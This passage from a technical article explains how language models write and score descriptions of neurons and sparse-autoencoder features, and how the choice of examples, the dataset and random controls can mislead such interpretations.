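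Researchers now mostly apply the method to SAE features. A widely used version comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. A program runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and collects each feature's activations. It then shows the explainer 40 activating texts of 32 tokens each, drawn from across the feature's activation range. The prompt contains:

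- an instruction to find patterns in the texts and give a short description of what they have in common;
- the texts, with the activating tokens between special marks;
- the activation strength of each marked token, listed after the text;
- rules for the answer, such as not listing several possible interpretations and not mentioning the marks;
- a few worked examples that show the explainer what is expected.

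One of the worked examples uses three texts. The marked tokens are in bold here.

| Text | Activation strengths |
|---|---|
| and he was **over the moon** to find | over 5, the 6, moon 9 |
| we'll be laughing **till the cows come home**! Pro | till 5, the 5, cows 8, come 8, home 8 |
| but really there's more **than meets the eye** | than 5, meets 7, the 6, eye 8 |

The model answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." This describes what the idioms mean, and counting shared words would not produce it, because the only word all three idioms share is "the". The "positive sentiment" part is less certain. A unit that responds only to positive idioms would give three cheerful examples, but a unit that responds to all idioms would sometimes do so too. Testing the unit on a text in which somebody "kicked the bucket" would help distinguish the two.

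Some versions of the method include texts that don't activate the unit. *Group-SAE* (2024) gave its explainer ten activating texts and ten random ones for each feature. Random texts help to rule out descriptions that fit almost anything, but they will rarely contain a gloomy idiom. OpenAI reported higher scores with a more targeted approach, in which GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

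Other details of the prompt made little difference to the scores. When Paulo and colleagues removed the activation strengths from the prompt, the median scores fell by only 0.01. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't raise them. With that prompt, descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, scored about as well as those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or by a person. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human ones.

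However good the explainer is, this kind of description also can't capture anything outside the 32-token window or the unit's effect on the rest of the network. The neuron that depends on both "category: reptiles" and an earlier "idae" would look like a simple phrase detector if the "idae" fell outside the excerpt. To illustrate the second limit, OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and its top-activating texts would look the same either way. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. For such features, they propose describing the effect on the model's output instead, which requires changing the feature's activation while the model generates text.

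### How to score a description

A description is a hypothesis, and we can test it on texts that the explainer hasn't seen. In each of the three common tests, a second language model gets the description but not the unit's activations.

**Simulation** is the test that Bills and colleagues introduced. The second model predicts the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation r between the predicted and the true values. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the model predicts 0, 0, 4 and 4. Both lists have a mean of 2, so the deviations from the mean are (−2, −2, −2, 6) and (−2, −2, 2, 2), and

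r = (4 + 4 − 4 + 12) / √(48 × 16) ≈ 0.58.

A prediction of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would get a perfect score of 1, because correlation ignores scale. The score therefore measures how well a description predicts the pattern of activations, but not their absolute size.

In **detection**, the only question is whether a whole text activates the unit. For example, the invented unit activates on "bank" when "river" comes earlier, but the explainer might describe it as "the word 'bank'".

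| Text | Activates the unit? | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| We walked along the river bank | yes | yes |
| The river rose until it topped the bank | yes | yes |
| Herons nest in the river's steep bank | yes | yes |
| Mud slid into the river from the bank | yes | yes |
| The bank raised its interest rates | no | yes |
| She paid the cheque in at the bank | no | yes |
| The recipe needs two eggs | no | no |
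| The match ended in a draw | no | no |

The judge was right on six of the eight texts, so its accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It found all four activating texts (a recall of 1), but only four of its six positive answers were correct (a precision of 0.67). If the two texts about money had been random texts like the last two, the same inadequate description would have scored 1.

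Researchers usually run detection with a random sample of other texts, which is a weakness. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features activate on less than 0.1% of the data, so such a sample will seldom contain the feature's most activating word in a different context. They suggest looking for counterexamples among the texts that activate similar features. They cite studies that tested descriptions this way and found that a significant fraction didn't distinguish the feature from similar ones.

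**Fuzzing** tests a description on individual tokens. The judge receives texts with some tokens marked and determines whether every marked token fits the description. For the example unit, the right answer is yes for "river **bank**" and no for "**river** bank". A description such as "texts about rivers" might do well on detection but badly on fuzzing, because it doesn't specify which word activates the unit.

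A description can also score well on fuzzing but badly on other tests. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that activates on words like "is", which the explainer described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". Its fuzzing score was 0.9, because the judge could recognise the right words when they were marked. Its detection score was 0.43, worse than guessing, because nearly any English text contains a verb of that kind. Another feature, which responds to parts of web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A judge can easily tell that a marked web address fits the description, but predicting which parts of the address will activate the feature is much harder.

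Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts. The ratings correlated best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Simulation has become less common mainly because it costs more to run. To score one feature on 100 texts, detection needs about 17,000 input tokens, while simulation needs about 105,000 in its most efficient form. That form requires access to the judge's probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, which providers of leading closed models don't give. Without those probabilities, simulation needs nearly 500,000 tokens.

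### How good are current descriptions?

Paulo and colleagues found median detection scores of about 0.75 for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used Gemini Flash to describe and score features in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. Across four collections of text, mean detection scores were between 0.66 and 0.69 and mean simulation scores were between 0.57 and 0.71, but the scores of individual features varied greatly with the choice of examples. We can't conclude from the lower detection scores that descriptions have become worse, because the models, features and scoring rules all differ.

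A score of 0.75 can overstate how useful a description is, because it comes from a test in which half the texts activate the feature. Suppose a judge recognises 62% of activating texts and correctly rejects 88% of the others, for an accuracy of 0.75. If we used the description to search a million ordinary texts, of which 1,000 activate the feature, the judge would correctly flag 620 texts and wrongly flag 119,880. Only about one in 200 of the flagged texts would activate the feature. Such a description may still help a researcher understand the feature, but it would be nearly useless for predicting when the feature will be active.

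In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people check descriptions against the examples. They obtained descriptions of 16,384 SAE features in Gemma 2 9B from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and scored each description by detection, fuzzing and its similarity to the texts. Three interpretability researchers then used all this evidence to judge a selection of features, and a classifier extended each researcher's judgements to the remaining features. By this method, between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others seemed to have no coherent pattern in their examples, in which case no explainer could have described them well.

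These percentages are rough. Each researcher assigned final categories to only about 100 features by hand, and the classifier's labels agreed poorly with a reference set of 233 features that one of the paper's authors labelled with help from another language model. The comparison with automatic scores is more informative. Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by score alone, which accepted 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained. The default cut-off was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter cut-off would probably have rejected more of them.

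One feature activated on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a different feature. The description "words beginning with 'sta'" fits all of the first feature's examples but misses this exception. One of the researchers noticed it only when reading the examples of both features side by side.

Descriptions can also fail on a different kind of text. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE features to find differences between groups of survey answers. He reports that the descriptions supplied with many SAEs are usually poor on data unlike the SAE's training text, so he has an explainer write new ones from examples in the researcher's own dataset and tests them on answers the explainer hasn't seen.

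## How many examples should be kept, and from which part of the activation range?

A unit's description depends heavily on which examples the describer reads. Erhan and colleagues asked how many examples to keep but assumed they would be the ones that activate the unit most, an assumption researchers have since questioned.

### Rules for choosing the examples

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number of inputs, k, such as the top 20. A relative threshold keeps every input whose activation reaches some share of the unit's maximum, and a top percentage keeps, say, the strongest 1% of inputs. Quantile sampling sorts the activating inputs by activation, divides them into groups of equal size (deciles, for example) and draws the same number from each group.

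These rules can select very different examples, depending on how a unit's activations are distributed. Suppose two units each activate on 1,000 texts. The first unit's activations are spread evenly between zero and the maximum. The second unit's are mostly weak, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a maximum of 7.5.

| Rule | Even unit: texts kept | Even unit: weakest kept | Skewed unit: texts kept | Skewed unit: weakest kept |
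|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 98% of maximum | 20 | 52% of maximum |
| Top 1% | 10 | 99% | 10 | 61% |
| At least 80% of maximum | 200 | 80% | 2 or 3 | 80% |
| At least 50% of maximum | 500 | 50% | 24 | 50% |

A relative threshold keeps only strong examples but may leave too few to compare. Fixing k ensures there are enough, although on the skewed unit some are only half as strong as the strongest. Quantile sampling includes much weaker examples. Half of the skewed unit's activations are below 9% of the maximum, so half of a quantile sample is too, and only one example in ten is above 31%.

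Concept induction takes examples from both ends of the activation range. It searches a hierarchy of concepts for one that covers a set of positive images and excludes a set of negative ones. Positive images must activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative images to at most 20%. The gap between these thresholds makes the contrast clearer by keeping doubtful cases out of both sets. But it also leaves the middle of the range unexamined, which contains 600 of the even unit's 1,000 inputs and about 220 of the skewed unit's.

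A threshold based on the maximum is also sensitive to a single extreme value. If one odd input activates a unit ten times as strongly as anything else, a threshold at 80% of the maximum keeps only that input. Language models often produce such values on the special marker that opens a text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found 62 SAE features in a Llama model that activate almost exclusively on this marker. The model has read nothing else at that point, so the activation is identical for every text. All the texts therefore tie, and the top 20 are an arbitrary selection of unrelated texts. Leaving out the marker avoids this problem. Paulo and colleagues did so for the Gemma models because they had heard that the SAEs were not trained on it.

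### Too few or too many

A small set of examples will share many properties by chance. If a property is unrelated to the unit and occurs in a share q of ordinary texts, the chance that k independent examples all have it is qᵏ. Suppose there are 1,000 such properties, each found in half of all texts. On average, five examples would share about 31 of them and nine would share about two, while 20 would almost certainly share none. Properties found in 80% of texts are harder to rule out. If all 1,000 were that common, 20 examples would still share about 11, but 40 would probably share none.

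More examples help with this, but they also bring in weaker and more varied cases. Suppose 1,000 windows of text activate a unit, and 150 of them, including the top 20, concern one narrow concept. An explainer that sees only the top 20 will probably name that concept. If no other window in the dataset concerns that concept, the description has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.15 (150 of the 1,000 activating windows).

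A random sample of 20 activating windows would contain about three of the 150, so the explainer might miss the narrow concept and write a broader description. If that description fits 900 of the 1,000 activating windows and 2,100 of the 99,000 windows that do not activate the unit, its recall is 0.9 and its precision is 0.3.

The choice of test affects which description scores better. In a detection test with 100 activating windows from the whole range and 100 others, the narrow description would correctly classify about 57.5% of the windows and the broad one about 94%. If the activating windows all came from the top 20, the narrow description would get a perfect score. But in a search of the whole dataset, 70% of the windows matching the broad description would be false positives.

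Quantile sampling doesn't change the average much, but it reduces the variation. If the 150 windows about the narrow concept are also the 150 strongest, drawing two from each decile gives two from the top 100 and, on average, one from the next 100, for an average total of three. The quantile sample always contains at least two of these windows, while about one random sample in six would contain fewer than two.

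### What Paulo and colleagues measured

Paulo and colleagues tested both choices on more than 500 SAE features. They scored each description on 100 texts that activated the feature (ten from each decile) and 100 that did not.

The number of examples made little difference. With 10, 20, 40 and 60 examples, the median fuzzing scores were 0.73, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75, and the median detection scores were 0.71, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73. The gain from 10 to 40 is small compared with the differences between features, since the middle half of detection scores at 40 examples ran from 0.63 to 0.85. The drop from 40 to 60 could easily be chance. The small overall effect fits the calculation above, in which most accidental properties disappear within about the first 20 examples. But Paulo and colleagues caution that the levelling-off may be specific to their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, and a stronger model might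 make better use of 60 examples. The small gain also might not reflect greater accuracy. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that more examples may simply make the descriptions more general, which tends to raise scores on a test with equal numbers of activating and other texts.

The part of the range the examples came from mattered more than how many were kept. Descriptions written from the top examples alone scored lower on average than those written from random activating examples or from a quantile sample. Random and quantile sampling gave very similar results, as we would expect if stratifying mainly reduces variation. Descriptions from the top examples were better at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that did, especially in the lower activation deciles.

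From one feature's top examples, the explainer described it as "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole activation range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description that mentioned them scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one. The wider sample suggests that the feature responds at least partly to a string of letters, a pattern that was not apparent from the top examples.

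For the other feature, the explainer did better with the top examples. It described the feature as food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. Given examples from across the range, it produced a vague statement about words near prepositions and articles, apparently because the weak examples obscured the pattern. That statement scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

The average result partly reflects how the test was built. Ninety of the 100 activating texts came from below the top decile, so a description had to fit weak activations to score well. Paulo and colleagues say that the advantage of broad sampling would disappear if they scored only on the strongest examples. Whether weak activations deserve this much attention depends on what the description is for. An SAE feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, so a strong activation matters more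 than a weak one. For the skewed unit above, the top decile accounts for about a third of the total activation, so a description that fits only the top decile would leave out about two-thirds of what the feature contributes.

### Current practice

Several recent methods combine strong and weak examples. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) sort documents into quantile groups by highest activation and add a group that doesn't activate the feature. They give the explainer ten short excerpts, labelled by group. To test the resulting description, they have a language model use it to predict which group each of 50 documents came from. This rewards descriptions that capture differences in activation strength, which a yes-or-no test would miss.

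| Work | Examples per feature | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 | The whole activation range |
| *Circuit Insights*, baseline method | 15 | Drawn from the top 1,000 |
| Naghashyar and colleagues | Up to 5 | The top |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | 10 | The top |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama explainer | 20 | Five from each quarter of the range |
| Delisle and Tan | Up to 30 | Up to ten from the top, plus five from each quarter |
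| Dugan and colleagues | 10 | Spread over the quantile groups, including inactive documents |

Delisle and Tan's approach seems a sensible compromise. The top ten examples make a clear pattern easy to see, and the other 20 can show where the pattern stops. Labelling the groups, as Dugan and colleagues do, also lets the explainer give the weak examples less weight.

Dugan and colleagues mark a token in an example only if its activation is more than 10% of the feature's maximum. For a unit like the skewed one above, more than half of the activating texts would have no marked token, and the explainer would have to guess which token activated the unit.

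Longer examples also leave room for fewer of them in the explainer's prompt. Forty windows of 32 tokens take up 1,280 tokens, the same as ten windows of 128. Paulo and colleagues found that small changes in window length had little effect on the scores. They still expect features that depend on longer contexts to need longer windows, and therefore either fewer examples or a more capable explainer.

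### Would another sample give the same result?

Most descriptions come from a single set of examples. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much depends on that set. They took roughly 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the collection of text (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia, or computer code);
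- the draw, meaning which examples they happened to pick;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini);
- the wording of the description, using three paraphrases of each.

For each feature, they picked ten texts at random from the 100 that activated it most strongly in a collection of 10,000. They did this five times, generating and scoring a new description each time. All the examples therefore came from the top 1% of the collection, so the experiment doesn't compare the top of the activation range with the rest.

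They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 when each feature gets the same score every time, and 0 when one feature's repeated scores differ as much as the scores of different features. They follow the convention that a value below 0.5 is poor. The table lists Pythia first, then Apertus. Purity, the fourth score, measures whether the texts that activate a feature most are the ones that fit its description.

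| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Low values for the collection do not necessarily mean that the scores are unreliable, because a feature may really behave differently on code and on encyclopedia articles. That explanation does not apply to low values for the draw. Taken at face value, they mean that a feature's simulation score in one draw is almost no help in predicting its score in the next.

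But the draws seem to have differed systematically. On Pythia, the mean simulation score over all features was 0.52 in the third draw and −0.12 in the fifth. If each draw had chosen texts independently at random for each feature, these means should have agreed to within a few hundredths. On Apertus, too, the third draw had the highest mean (0.46) and the fifth the lowest (−0.13). This may be because each draw used the same random seed for every feature and so picked texts of the same ranks.

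This matters because the version of the intraclass correlation used for draws counts a shift common to all features as instability. If two features score 0.7 and 0.6 in one draw and 0.3 and 0.2 in the next, the intraclass correlation is −0.78, even though their order and the gap between them are unchanged.

Comparing rankings avoids this problem and also shows instability. Van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten best features in each draw. For simulation, the lists overlapped 0.82 times as much as expected by chance on Pythia and 0.97 times as much on Apertus. For detection, the figures were 2.1 and 1.0. Even twice the chance level is very little overlap, because two random lists of ten from 239 features share less than half a feature on average.

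Part of the instability in detection probably comes from the test's small size. With ten activating texts and ten others, one misjudged text changes the score by 0.05, and the standard deviation between features was only 0.05 to 0.06. A larger test might well show more stable differences.

The scores were also much lower than in the other experiments. Gemini Flash's descriptions based on the top ten texts had a mean simulation score of 0.74 on Pythia, while the mean over the five draws was about 0.19. The collection may have been too small for a pool of 100. In the experiment on collections, only 143 of 258 Pythia features had at least ten activating texts in the main collection. So for many features, most of a pool of 100 would have been texts that activated the feature barely or not at all.

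The descriptions varied less than the scores. For one feature, two draws produced the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation score was 0.25 in one draw and 0.73 in the other. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the difference to the texts used for scoring.

The average cosine similarity between the descriptions' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) was 0.89 across draws on Pythia and 0.88 on Apertus. The scale is compressed, so these averages indicate less agreement than they might seem to. Paraphrases of one description averaged about 0.94, while a feature whose descriptions had no obvious concept in common still got 0.81. Another feature, with a similarity of 0.88, was described as "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" in one draw and "Technical questions or discussions, often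 from forums" in another. Both descriptions are about technical writing, but they would lead a reader to expect quite different texts.

A description from one sample of ten probably identifies the general subject, but its details may depend on the sample. We could check this by generating descriptions from several different samples and keeping only what recurs. A score from a single small test is a poor basis for choosing which features to study. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw, and ask researchers to report how many examples and draws they used and how they selected the examples.

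### Near-duplicates and diversity

The calculation with qᵏ assumed independent examples, but the top examples often aren't. Web text contains many copies of the same licence, recipe or news report, and neighbouring windows of one document tend to resemble each other. If 15 of the top 20 texts are copies of one notice, the explainer has only six distinct examples. It may then describe the unit as responding to legal notices when the unit responds to a single word in this one.

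Removing exact copies is easy, and so is allowing only one window per document. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity, such as the share of words two texts have in common.

We can also select for variety directly. A standard rule from document search, maximal marginal relevance, picks the strongest example first and then repeatedly adds the example with the highest value of

λ × activation − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest example already chosen).

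Here activation is a fraction of the maximum, and λ sets the weight of activation relative to variety. Suppose λ is 0.5 and we have already chosen the top text. A near-copy with an activation of 0.99 and a similarity of 0.95 to that text scores 0.02. A different text with an activation of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.20 scores 0.30, so we add that one.

The drawback of choosing diverse examples is that the set no longer shows how common each kind is. If 95% of a unit's strong activations concern football and 5% concern chess, a diverse set of ten might contain five of each. The explainer would then describe the two subjects as equally important. One remedy is to group similar examples first and tell the explainer how many texts each group represents.

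### The size of the dataset

The top example also depends on how much data we search. If we add texts from the same source until the dataset is ten times as large, there is a 90% chance that the strongest example will be among the new texts. On average, 18 of the top 20 will be new. These figures hold for any distribution of activations, as long as the texts are independent and there are no ties.

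How much stronger the new examples are depends on the distribution of the unit's activations. If the activations can't exceed a certain value and many texts already come close to it, more data hardly changes the maximum. For the exponential unit, each tenfold increase in activating texts adds about 2.3 to the expected maximum, which rises from 7.5 for 1,000 texts to 14.4 for a million.

Keeping a fixed number of top examples selects a narrower part of the range as the dataset grows. The top 20 are the strongest 2% of 1,000 activating texts but only the strongest 0.002% of a million. Two researchers who both keep the top 20 may describe the same unit differently because one of them searched more text. A top percentage keeps the same part of the range, but 1% of a million is 10,000 texts, far more than an explainer can read. It is better to choose the range by percentage and then draw as many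 examples from it as the explainer can handle.

Small datasets, by contrast, may not contain enough activating texts. A concept that occurs in one text in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a collection of 10,000 texts. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens, about 30 times as many as van der Ben and colleagues used per collection. Even so, about 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE never activated, and 30% (including that 15%) activated no more than 200 times.

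Researchers can also find examples for more features without adding more text. When Paulo and colleagues ran the model on passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, instead of 256, the share of features that never activated fell to 5%. When they kept the shorter passages but switched to text closer to the SAE's training data, it fell to 1%. The features that did activate were about equally easy to describe on both collections, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76, so the better-matched text helped mainly by supplying examples for features that would otherwise have had none.

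## When do the top examples give a wrong picture of the unit?

Searching a different collection of text can change both what a unit seems to mean and how its description scores. The unit's top examples may all share one obvious property in one collection and a different one in another.

### The dataset can supply the pattern

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the same search on four collections of text. BERT puts a special token in front of each sentence, and they used that token's 768 final-layer activations as a summary of the sentence. They recorded these for 624,712 sentences: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 randomly chosen Wikipedia texts and 198,085 sentences from novels. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

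Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each collection. Its top Quora questions were about what a song means. Its top sentences from the question-answering dataset described historical events and began with a date. Its top sentences from the novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had searched only Quora would probably have described it as a neuron for song titles and seen no reason to doubt this.

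To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

| What the annotators read | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
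| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top examples are real, in that random sentences rarely have them, but they did not carry over from one collection to another. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, while a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one. This average probably comes from only a few neurons, because the 25 sets were spread over four collections. The annotators also differed a lot in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 per set for one to 1.6 for another.

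Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, so a linear classifier can identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. In this invented example, the space has two dimensions and the neuron's activation is the first coordinate. The highest value in each collection is in bold.

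| Collection | Subject of the cluster | Position | Neuron | Random direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Song meanings | (5, 1) | **5** | 3.8 |
| Questions | Programming | (1, 5) | 1 | **4.6** |
| Questions | Relationship advice | (−3, −2) | −3 | −3.4 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | (4, −3) | **4** | 0 |
| Encyclopedia | Population figures | (−1, 4) | −1 | **2.6** |
| Encyclopedia | Geography | (−4, 0) | −4 | −2.4 |

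Whatever direction we choose, some cluster of sentences lies farthest along it, and most of the top ten will come from that cluster. They will look coherent because the cluster is coherent, even though the neuron here has no particular connection to songs or dates.

To support this account, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. If the top sentences all come from one cluster, the two sets of distances should overlap. The overlap score averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are low for a measure that can reach 1, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

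Some directions do have a meaning of their own. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Most of these trends held only within some of the collections, and the researchers call the directions behind them "dataset-level". Only 1.6% of pairs rose in all four collections or fell in all four. That is still far more than the 0.06% or so expected if the trends in the four collections were unrelated, so a few directions seem to track something general. They would be hard to recognise from ten sentences, though, because the tokens with the most steady trends were the quotation mark and words such as "can" and "is", and a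 reader would not notice that "can" was slightly more common than usual.

A few unusual sentences also appeared among the top examples for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten Quora sentences for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. The patterns remained after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so unusual sentences were only part of the problem.

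Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Comparing the activations also helps, because a search for the top ten sentences always returns ten, even if nothing in the dataset activates the unit strongly. When the researchers compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the unit less than any of the ten from the other, which is a good reason to distrust the weaker set. If different patterns appear at similar activations, the safest description includes its scope, such as "on Quora questions, responds most to questions about songs".

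The main experiment covers the last layer of one model, and the researchers looked only informally at two earlier layers. The evidence for SAE features is less direct. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's scores on one collection did not predict its scores on another well, and Carlson found that ready-made descriptions fitted new kinds of text badly. Researchers may also wrongly conclude that an SAE feature is "dead" because it never activates on a given collection. This error doesn't arise with BERT's neurons, which have some value on every sentence.

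Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried to activate such features. They sampled 1,850 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B that the website Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each feature, they found the words that it makes the model more or less likely to produce and built 1,600 prompts from them. At least one prompt worked for 62% of the features from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) and 9.1% of those from the feed-forward layers. But they counted any activation as a success, and 73% of the revived features responded to a prompt of just two tokens, the marker that opens a text and one other. Activation on such short prompts is weak evidence of what the features do in ordinary text.

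### Random directions can look meaningful too

In BERT, random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported something similar for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They ranked images held out from training either by the activation of a single unit or by the activation along a random direction. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, all with a round lower stroke, and the top images for one random direction were almost all 5s. In a larger image classifier, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to belong together. The paper concludes that the information lies in the activation space as a whole and that individual units have no special status.

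This conclusion rests on a few rows of pictures that the researchers judged by eye, with no count of how often a row was coherent. With only ten digits, ten top images will often look alike anyway. Still, we should expect random directions to do fairly well on this test. If the activation vectors have similar norms, a direction's top examples are the ones whose vectors point closest to it, so they tend to share features that the layer represents. Their coherence is evidence that the layer groups similar inputs together, but much weaker evidence that the network uses this particular direction for anything.

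*Network Dissection* offers a stricter test because it compares all of a unit's high activations with labelled regions. A later paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), applied random rotations to the activations of an image classifier. A rotation keeps every distance between activation vectors, and so loses no information, but it replaces each unit with a mixture of units. If meaningful directions were common, the mixtures should match labels about as well as the original units, but they matched significantly worse. For most concepts shown in the paper, the best single unit also fitted better than the best mixture, both by IoU and by the look of its top image patches.

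Both findings can be true. Suppose a layer has one unit with activation d for dogs and another with activation c for cars, each equal to 10 when the object is present and 0 otherwise. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives two mixtures:

| Photograph | d | c | (d + c)/√2 | (d − c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Car | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Dog beside a car | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
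| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top examples for (d − c)/√2 are all dogs and look as coherent as those for d, but this mixture does not respond to a dog beside a car. A comparison with labels across the whole dataset would count these missed dogs, but someone who saw only the top nine photographs would not know about them.

Single units in an image classifier may be special because the network applies its cut-off at zero to each unit separately, so it treats the units' own directions differently from any mixture of them. BERT's final-layer output does not go through such a cut-off, which could be why its neurons did no better than random directions. However, the two studies also used very different tests.

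SAEs are supposed to find directions that mean something, but high scores for their descriptions may not show that they have. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random parameters. They scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. In a control version, the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred, and the scores were close to chance.

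A random network has learned nothing, but it still produces similar activations each time it processes the same token, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on one word. The feature's top examples all contain that word, so the explainer names it and the judge's task is easy. The control removes this regularity, which is consistent with its low scores.

Heap and colleagues could tell trained and random models apart by another measure. For each feature, they calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token in its top examples, and then the entropy of these shares, −Σ p log p. The entropy is 0 for a feature that activates on only one token and 2 bits for one that activates equally on four. In trained models, the entropy rose from early layers to late ones, while in random models it tended to stay low. An SAE on a trained model may thus find features that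 a random model lacks, even if the average description score is the same for both. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. An SAE's encoder calculates each feature's activation, and its decoder holds the feature directions. In one version, they kept each decoder direction close to its random starting point. When descriptions were written from up to 15 top examples, this SAE's features had a mean detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

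That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because training could freely change the encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature. The decoder could change too. It only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, which leaves room for a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. A second version, with a frozen random encoder, is a better test of whether random activation patterns can be described, and roughly 30% of its features scored above 0.7. So a random direction quite often gets a description that works tolerably well, but much less often than a direction whose activations the SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

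The remedy is to run the whole procedure on a control, such as random directions or an untrained copy of the network. If a unit's description scores 0.85, we also need to know what the control's descriptions score on the same test.

### A unit with two meanings may get one label

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. MILAN's description of the neuron for dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes, an omission that *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* lists as a semantic error. MILAN probably encourages such omissions because people rarely name two unrelated things in one phrase, so its captioning model tends to give such phrases a low probability. In their prompt for text, Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer not to list several interpretations, which also encourages omissions.

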